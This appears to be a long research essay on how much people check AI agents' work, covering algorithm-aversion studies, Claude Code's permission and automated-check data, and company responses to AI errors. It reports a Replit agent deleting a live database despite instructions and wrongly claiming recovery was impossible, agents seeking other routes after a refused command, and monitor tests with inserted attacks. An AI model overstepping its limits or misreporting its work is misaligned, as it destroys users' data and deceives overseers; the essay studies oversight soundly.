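Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as business school admissions officers and predict past students' percentile rank within their class from data such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In a practice stage, some people watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each one, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own later predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

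*An example data analysis*, which reworks the original data, reports that 64% of the 181 people who had not seen the model's predictions bet on the model, compared with 24% of the 180 who had. Most of the people who had seen the predictions chose badly, since people's errors on this task were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. In two more studies, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet watching the model still made them less willing to rely on it.

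Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model predict more accurately, so bad luck during the practice round does not explain the result. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even those who saw the model do better bet on it significantly less often than people who had never watched it. In the fourth, the difference could have been chance. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but their confidence in themselves barely changed after they saw their own larger ones.

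If office workers react to agents the same way, they could put a person back in charge after seeing an agent make one mistake, even where the agent does better work. This reaction could persist as AI improves a great deal, because even a very good agent makes some mistakes. But these studies offered an all-or-nothing choice between a person and a model, which few real jobs present.

### How little control people ask for

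Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let people use a model's predictions but adjust them within limits. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and were told beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 points on average. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could change each prediction by up to 10 points. A second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change.

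| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

Even if every two-point adjustment went in the right direction, the model's average error would fall only from 17.5 points to 15.5. People accepted a two-point limit almost as readily as a ten-point limit, and then left a third of the allowed adjustment unused.

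In a further study, people who had worked with an adjustable model were more satisfied than those who had to accept its predictions. They also had a higher opinion of the model and were more willing to keep using an algorithm after seeing their results. But more control did not always lead to better predictions. In an experiment from an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people overrule the model completely on half of their predictions raised the share who chose it from 47% to 77%, but as a group they predicted no better than people with no control.

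A middle level of delegation suits people who want some say, but not over everything. In preliminary interviews by Zhou and colleagues, seven of the eight participants disliked seeing only the finished result, and one would rather do a job unaided than check every step.

A developer can satisfy the same wish much more easily by letting the payroll manager choose the payslip's layout and how the program rounds cents, while keeping the overtime formula out of her reach. She might like the program better for it, but she could not add the missing bonus to the regular rate. Still, participants in these experiments predicted test scores for a few dollars at most. A manager who has to explain wrong payslips to 400 workers may insist on more control than a two-point adjustment.

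### The opposite preference

Other experiments have found that people favour advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, and let them revise their guesses. Someone who changed her guess from 140 pounds to 150 would have moved 10 of the 23 pounds towards the advice, or 43% of the way. On average, people moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

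The gap also appeared when people forecast how popular songs would be and whether one stranger would find another attractive. The 119 researchers who tried to guess the result of the dating experiment predicted, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

The findings are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. In Logg and colleagues' study, 66% of people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes chose its estimate over their own, close to the 64% who bet on the business-school model before watching it perform. The aversion seems to come from seeing errors, and people who use AI agents at work see errors regularly.

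Unlike the ordinary participants, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice. Professionals may therefore keep a task for humans because they trust their own judgment, even if they have no particular objection to algorithms.

Distrust also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, consumers responded slightly negatively to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion came close to zero in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. It was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management.

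MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another pooled analysis, covering 163 studies. People preferred AI only if they thought it was more capable than a person and did not think the task called for personal treatment. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Robots drew the most negative responses in one of the two analyses and relatively favourable ones in the other.

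People may prefer human advice more strongly when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* reports a strong preference for human advice among people who had to decide whether to follow it. The preference faded among people who only judged the advice as outsiders.

Customers are unlikely to demand a person for work as impersonal as payroll code, but they may well demand one in a clinic. Even there, they want someone who deals with them, which gives the clinic no particular reason to have a person check an agent's plan in the back office. Logg and colleagues mention Stitch Fix, a clothing company that uses both algorithms and human stylists to choose clothes and includes a personal note from a stylist in each shipment. Such a note could reassure a customer even if the stylist had little part in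 the choice.

### What people say and what they do

Large surveys have found that many people use AI despite distrusting it. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. About two-thirds of the employees who used it at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. In a survey of about 49,000 developers by the programmers' website Stack Overflow the same year, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it.

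Those questions were about AI in general, and people may misreport their own habits. Zhou and colleagues recorded both opinions and results in their experiment on when to check an agent. Participants wanted frequent checks on elaborate jobs, such as planning a trip, and few on jobs that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping cart. But the simulated agent was least reliable per step when shopping, and checks along the way saved the most time there (17%, compared with 7% in image editing). If users decide how often to check by how important a job feels, they may check too little on the jobs that would benefit most.

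One participant compared the agent to a new employee, whose manager wants to see the intermediate steps at first but may be content with only the finished work after several jobs without errors. If most people think this way, their wish for a middle level of delegation will pass as the agent builds a good record.

### One dangerous command

A person who stays involved still has to notice what is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic instead made an automated check the default for many of its customers. The check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

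Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of them (89%).

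Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

With both the check and the testers in place, 943 commands would have been stopped, only six more than with the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, so they did little to make up for its failures.

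If an employee paid $60 an hour takes ten seconds to read a request, each reading costs about 17 cents. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and employees catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate, a company would spend about $1,230 on reading for each one they stop. If the automated check is already running, each additional dangerous command that a person stops would cost about $29,000. That could be a fair price for saving a production database, but few companies would pay it to protect ordinary files.

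The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. More frequent approval requests can therefore make each approval less effective, an assumption built into the models of check intervals without much evidence. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so long sessions may have differed in other ways too.

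The 13.6% figure is probably too low for people protecting their own work. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and someone guarding a real company's files might read more carefully. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product, and it does not report how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands in the study. That omission matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, these problems would have to be very large to close a 75-percentage-point gap.

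Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the automated check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. With this check in place, people remain involved mainly to handle exceptions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

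### Checking larger pieces

Anthropic's test covered approval of single actions, the finest level of delegation. Someone who reads one plan a day may check much better than someone who reads a hundred commands. Anthropic reports that users in real sessions reject plans far more often than single commands, although a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind.

Zhou and colleagues varied how much of an agent's work people reviewed at a time, from a whole job of 8 to 16 steps to shorter stretches of it. With the shorter stretches, each check took 38% less time because people had to think about only the latest steps. People also spent 17% less time searching for mistakes, and the agent spent 22% less time redoing work.

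These savings are in time, and the experiment did not compare how many mistakes people caught under each arrangement. The preliminary study suggests that people can miss errors in large pieces of work as well. In 5 of its 40 trials, participants reviewing an agent's work missed an error. Some of these errors were matters of taste, such as a slightly expensive hotel in a better location. In a cooking game, people saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself.

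A more direct test would show different reviewers the same mistake at different levels. Some payroll managers would see a plan that leaves the bonus out of the overtime rate, others the edited line of code, and others the finished payslips. The share of managers who caught the mistake at each level would show whether checking at the middle level is more effective or only quicker.

### When the person makes the result worse

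Catching an error is useful only if the person doesn't also spoil correct work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each difference was expressed in standard deviations to put different tasks on one scale.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
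| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People who saw the AI's answer and made the final choice were right 69% of the time, so their involvement lowered accuracy by four points. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

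If that pattern holds over time, a reviewer who improves an AI's decisions today could make them worse once the AI is better than she is, even if she reviews them the same way. A 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh at Stanford had a similar result with a more recent kind of AI. Doctors who diagnosed written cases with GPT-4's help had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

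Two common remedies, having the AI explain its answer and having it show how confident it was, made no significant difference in the pooled experiments. This is a bad sign for laws that rely on overseers understanding a system's output well enough to correct it.

The result depends heavily on what the person is allowed to do. In more than 95% of the AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. In Anthropic's comparison, a combined system would stop a command if either the tester or the check objected, so adding a person could not reduce the number of dangerous commands it caught. Someone who can only stop things is in a weaker position, but she also has less power to spoil the work.

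Most of these experiments only loosely resemble the middle level. The person and the AI usually each made the same complete decision, whereas a manager who approves a plan does a different part of the job from the agent that carries it out. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the subtasks in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, so the gain could have been chance. Combinations of people and AI did significantly better at creating things, such as texts or images, than at choosing between fixed options, and much of what agents do is closer to creating. But there were few studies of creation, and their average gain of 0.19 could also have been chance.

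Judging by the split between +0.46 and −0.54, plan approval will probably improve results as long as the manager has information the agent lacks. At the payroll company, that might be a bonus that isn't in any file the agent can open. Once the agent has the records and applies wage law better than she does, her changes to the overtime formula are more likely to add mistakes than fix them. But she may still be the only one who knows that the company is about to replace the bonus with a pay rise.

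## Usage records from coding agents

People who use coding agents choose a level of delegation with their own work at stake. Few laws specify who must approve code before it runs, and although some companies have added sign-off rules after outages, most programmers can set the level themselves. The software also logs much of what they do. Coding is therefore the best place to measure delegation granularity directly and to see how involved people stay when no licence or mandate requires it.

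### How the records are made

A session with a coding agent is a series of turns. In each turn, the person types a prompt and the agent takes a chain of actions until it finishes, it asks a question, or the person interrupts it. The program automatically keeps a log, which companies call telemetry, of how long each turn lasted, what the agent did and what the person approved.

Finding out who chose the approach requires reading the conversation. Companies usually use a language model for this, because there are too many sessions for people to read and customers expect privacy. If the payroll manager types "count production bonuses in the regular rate" and the agent picks the file to edit, the model should label her instruction a planning decision and the agent's choice an execution decision.

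Neither method can show how carefully she thought before approving something. The records also end with the session, so they leave out a colleague's later review and the first wrong payslip.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

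Anthropic explains this by saying that experienced users supervise differently. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next request, while someone who has turned approvals off can only interrupt or wait until the turn ends. This is plausible, but the study compared people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

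Most turns are short, so even a user who approves no individual actions hears from the agent often. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers chose to share, the median for Claude Code was about 20 seconds. Only the longest turns come anywhere near the 3.2-hour interval in the payroll example. In Anthropic's records, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. The rise was smooth, whereas better models alone would probably have produced a jump at each release.

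People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical context it lacked (32%). When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Both reasons are closer to planning than to inspecting commands.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies build on its models, although it could see only their individual actions. About 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, which have too many steps for people to want to approve each one. These figures are upper limits, because the model used to label the actions sometimes marked a human as involved when none was.

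### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of the middle level, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning (the goal, the approach and the standard for finished work) or execution (files, code and commands), and attributed it to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions.

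This closely matches the middle level, but because of the study's method, 70% is probably too high for coding work as a whole. A person starts each of these sessions with a request, so she tends to get credit for a planning decision even if she leaves the rest to the agent. The study also left out sessions with nobody present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. For example, it would not include a director who has agents run payroll unattended.

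People who knew more about a task handed over more of it at a time. An expert's prompt led to about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Expertise here means knowledge of the job rather than of programming, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a script must enforce. Chains of actions were longest, at about 16, when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

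Experts also got better results. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher, after adjusting for the type of work, its value and several other differences. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. This suggests that users' knowledge affects the outcome. But models rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and users may look more expert when a session goes well.

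"Verified" also means less than it sounds. It requires a concrete sign of success, such as passed tests or code that the user saved to the project, and the overtime program could show both even though it leaves out the bonus.

### Approving actions and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for single actions at 93% and conceded that someone who reviews every action carefully may do better than an automated check.

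The settings people chose are better evidence that they were tired of being asked for permission than a 97% approval rate, which could mean only that nearly all the requests were harmless. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of the people who used the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week.

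On 14 August, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Enterprise customers and developers who pay by use still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to switch them too. On 22 October, it announced that the check would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. By default, a program would now check actions that some users had been approving by hand and others had been letting run unchecked.

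Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, one as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that were checked automatically. Users had chosen their own settings, so those who approved by hand may have been doing more dangerous work. Still, together with the experiment on 1,053 paid testers, the comparison suggests that approving single actions was not preventing much harm.

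The 39% figure needs more careful interpretation because formal plans are fairly rare. In Baumann and colleagues' records, the command for submitting a finished plan appears 2,966 times. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, so at most a quarter of those sessions could have included such a plan. In the rest, people set the direction through ordinary prompts or left it to the agent. People who ask for a plan presumably intend to read it, so the rejection rate would probably be lower if every user had to approve one.

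The same records allow a rough check on Anthropic's figure of 39%. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and 14.7% of the interrupted turns ended just as the agent handed over a plan. The data include 229,000 prompts, so users would have interrupted between 1,000 and 1,500 plans, depending on how many of the prompts went to Claude Code. That would be a third to a half of all the plans, which makes Anthropic's figure believable.

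Reading plans does not necessarily produce more rejections per minute than reading individual requests. If a person spends ten seconds on each request and refuses 3% of them, she reads for about five and a half minutes per refusal. To match that with plans, she would have to read each one in a little over two minutes. The advantage of reviewing plans is that a rejection can change the agent's direction, since the agent has usually written no code yet. An agent that is refused a single command will often look for another way to reach the same goal. Anthropic does not report how often the rejected plans were wrong or whether the next ones were better.

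### Whether people are keeping the plan

By the summer of 2026, people were giving up approving individual actions but still rejecting about two in five formal plans, though no professional body or regulator required them to read those plans. They may give up plan review next, in which case the human share of planning decisions should be falling. Anthropic reports that share as a single seven-month average, 70%, which can't show a trend. No monthly figures seem to be public from Anthropic or from OpenAI, GitHub or Cursor, which also sell coding agents, and the indirect measures disagree with one another.

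| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) | Anthropic |
| Estimated value of the average session | Baseline (October 2025) | 27% higher (April 2026) | Anthropic |
| Sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code | Under 20% (February 2026) | Over 50% (recent months, to September 2026) | Baumann and colleagues |
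| Turns in which the user interrupted or objected | About half | Roughly unchanged (January to September 2026) | Baumann and colleagues |
| AI research and development at Anthropic that Claude led | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic |

Together, the third and fourth rows are the best independent evidence that people are still directing the agents' work. Developers largely stopped writing code themselves in many sessions, but they kept objecting to the agent's work about as often as before. Only 59% of the code that agents produced reached the saved version, mostly because users left the rest out.

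However, these objections measure planning only loosely, because they include complaints that a finished feature doesn't work, which someone could make without having seen a plan. The model that identified objections agreed with human labels only 79% of the time in a test. The sample also changed as it grew from 205 projects to 707, and the company that makes the logging tool supplied about 16% of the sessions. Sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely are missing.

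Users objected at about the same rate whether or not they wrote part of the code themselves, but the code was less secure when the agent wrote nearly all of it. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in that code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. The projects may have differed, and a single scanner rule accounted for a third of the flaws. Still, a security flaw can go unnoticed in a program that seems to work, so users may not object to it as they would to a misplaced button.

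The 27% rise in the value of a session suggests that each planning decision covers more work, even if people still make 70% of those decisions. Some companies already describe delegating larger pieces of work. According to Anthropic, agents at the self-driving company Nuro run research and prepare code changes overnight, and engineers still review the finished changes in the morning.

The steepest change is inside Anthropic. In September, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure as one of three that could let the public follow AI development, alongside the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's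 own models, and people still supervised the work. If leading a piece of research includes choosing the approach, Anthropic's researchers gave up the plan level for about a quarter of their work in six months.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's products as of May 2026, up from a few percent in February 2025. Claude was therefore already doing much of the execution when it still led less than 1% of research. Planning may be following the same path about a year later. This evidence comes from only one company, whose staff have unusually good access to new models and know them better than most customers do.

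Outsiders have had little chance to check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 26% figure is good evidence of rapid change, but it is not a reliable measure of exactly how much planning people have given up.

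### Trust, habit, settings or better models

Growing trust would explain why automatic approval rises gradually with experience. Habit would also explain some of the rise, since a person who has clicked "approve" hundreds of times may stop reading without deciding that the agent is reliable. After a serious mistake, someone who trusted the agent may go back to checking its work, but someone who approves out of habit may not notice the mistake. The usage records cannot distinguish trust from habit, because the approvals look the same in both cases.

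When Anthropic recorded the rise from 20% to 40%, everyone who approved automatically had changed a setting to do so. Since 14 August, automated approval has been the default for new users, so a further rise would be weak evidence of growing trust. A seller that can change the check interval for many of its customers in one day may have more influence over this field than any insurer or court. The Stanford data show no visible change in how often developers interrupted or objected after the default changed, but they cover only a few weeks of the new default.

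Better AI models must also explain part of the change. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled in the same months that interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of customers' sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The economic models predict this combination of fewer errors and longer intervals between checks.

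Progress should affect plans more slowly, because even a better model lacks information that isn't in any file it can open. People's reasons for interrupting suggest that much of what they contribute is information of this kind. Companies can shrink that contribution by giving agents access to more files, and agents can ask more questions. The person would still have to choose what she wants, but she can often say that in one sentence at the start. That would leave her at the coarsest level of delegation, with the agent making the plan.

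Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when customers are comfortable letting its agents run for longer. For example, it reports that team and enterprise customers who use the automated check deliver about 25% more code changes, but early adopters may already have been more productive. Anthropic also has reasons to publish reassuring figures about human control, such as the 70%.

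The Stanford records are independent of Anthropic's analysis, but their figures on interruptions come only from Claude Code. They also contradict Anthropic's findings on one point. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked in about 3% of turns and people interrupted in 4.5%. Anthropic has since let three outside research groups study about 250,000 Claude conversations. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people handed consequential tasks to the AI in more than half of them, but this does not show whether they approved a plan first.

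Programmers may also not be representative of other workers. They can run a program, compare it with the previous version and usually undo a change, so they risk little by not approving each step. Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

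## What organisations changed after visible AI errors

Managers sometimes reverse the drift towards longer check intervals after a mistake, but only if they find out about it. An outage, for example, can convince them that errors do more damage than they had assumed, which gives them a reason to check more often.

### What makes an error visible

When an online shop stops taking orders, customers complain within minutes. Engineers can usually trace the failure to a recent change, and the company that approved the change loses the sales. A decision-maker has a reason to shorten the time between checks when an error surfaces quickly, has a traceable cause and costs her money.

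The payroll program that leaves out the bonus does none of this. The payslip doesn't show the faulty line of code, and the error saves the company money until somebody complains, so the company has no reason to check more often.

An error that takes a long time to surface can even make a weak review process look good. In July 2026, Microsoft released a fix for the servers that handle traffic to its office software, with a bug that could lock them up under a certain kind of load. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the faulty fix was in use worldwide for over three months before the company's November outage. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Before the outage, anyone who judged Microsoft's reviewers by results would have seen no reason to change anything.

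### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create programs by describing them. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. He noticed quickly and complained in public. He also recovered the data, after the agent had wrongly reported that this was impossible.

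Replit's chief executive apologised and offered a refund. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, and within a few months it released a planning mode in which users can discuss changes before the agent edits any code. The planning mode supports a middle level of delegation, but each user decides whether to turn it on. Separating the databases probably does more to prevent another deletion, because it protects users even when they are not paying attention.

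In one of two episodes at Amazon, a tool that shows customers of its cloud business, AWS, what they are spending went down in one region in December 2025. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls, said the same thing could happen with any tool, and received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon employees who used the agent had not always had colleagues review its code. An error that a company's engineers notice can therefore lead to a new human step, even if customers barely notice it.

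The second episode was much more expensive. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. The Financial Times reported that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

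Amazon denies making any such rule, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. It also says the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, which is hard to reconcile with the bad advice. Its other explanation, that its systems let one person's mistake spread too far, may still be true.

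Reports based on internal documents describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of Amazon's most important retail systems. Engineers had to document each change and have two people review it, apparently whether or not they had used AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. If each order lost on 5 March cost Amazon $2 in profit, the lost profit would have paid for about 250,000 half-hour reviews at $100 an hour, so even a company that was cutting staff could afford a second reviewer.

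The AI tool contributed to the smaller of these two outages. The larger one, which lost over 50 times as many orders, happened after someone deployed a change without going through the existing formal approval process, according to documents described by NDTV. This makes the reset weaker evidence that AI errors bring people back, though it is good evidence that expensive outages do.

The reset would have ended in June, and Amazon does not appear to have said whether it kept the second reviewer. In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that urged the company's engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible. The memo gives no definition of good practice for AI-assisted work, on the grounds that any definition would probably look outdated within a year. The same reasoning would count against a permanent rule about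 who must approve what.

### Deloitte and Klarna

The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a 2025 report on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee, about A$98,000. It said the findings were unaffected, and it does not appear to have announced any new review step.

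Deloitte lost 22% of its fee over the kind of mistake that is easiest to prove. Rudge could spot the errors because he knew the field, and anyone can check whether a reference exists. A poor argument in the same report would have been harder to find and much harder to trace to AI.

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025, its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. There had been no single embarrassing incident. The harm from poor service is spread across many customers, but a company can see it in complaints and lost customers, and the company bears much of the cost itself.

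Klarna kept its automation, however, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people. The new staff helped customers who wanted a person and did not check the assistant's answers to other customers.

| Response | Where a person re-entered the work | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's planning mode | Before the agent started, if the user chose | Became a regular feature |
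| Peer review at AWS | Before access to live systems | No end date announced |
| Two reviewers at Amazon's shop | After the change was written, before release | Due to end after 90 days |
| Deloitte's correction | No new step announced | Unknown |
| Klarna's recruitment | When a customer asked for a person | The AI's workload kept growing |

Only Replit's response involved a person in planning the agent's work. Managers who investigate an outage probably look for the last point where someone could have stopped it, which is usually just before release. The check they add there can catch a faulty change, but it doesn't give anyone more say over what the agent sets out to do.

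These cases almost certainly exaggerate how often firms respond, because an error that leads to no change gives journalists little to report. Suppose 100 firms have a serious AI error and 20 of them add a human check. If the press covers half of those 20 but only 5% of the other 80, the public will hear about ten firms that added a check and four that did not, so the response rate will look like 71% instead of 20%. An unknown number of firms also add checks quietly, which would bias the record the other way.

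### Sanctions for invented citations

Court decisions are less prone to this problem, since a judge may write about an AI error whether or not the lawyer's firm changes anything. They also offer a good test of visibility. A lawyer signs what the AI has researched or drafted, and if the document cites a case that does not exist, the judge or the opposing lawyers can discover this by looking it up. The signature shows who is responsible, and the penalty is public and falls on that lawyer personally.

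In the first well-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Willison (2025) had hoped at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but two years later he called this hope naive.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of earlier sanctions, so cases involving lawyers are a better test of deterrence. Vaquill (2026),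 a legal data company, counted the American cases that involved lawyers.

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

More lawyers were using AI each year, which could explain some of the rise in cases, even if each lawyer had become more careful, but not all of it. In an American Bar Association survey, 30% of lawyers already used AI in 2024, so the number of users could have grown at most a little over threefold the next year, while the cases rose 15-fold. The rest must come from heavier use by each lawyer, less careful checking, or judges and opponents who had learned to look for fake citations. There may still have been a deterrent effect, but it was too weak to outweigh all of these factors.

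New cases have since become less frequent. Charlotin's total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, but Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. AI use was still rising. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline in new cases.

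The decline may shrink as older cases emerge. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Britain also shows no decline yet. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases on 28 October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*.

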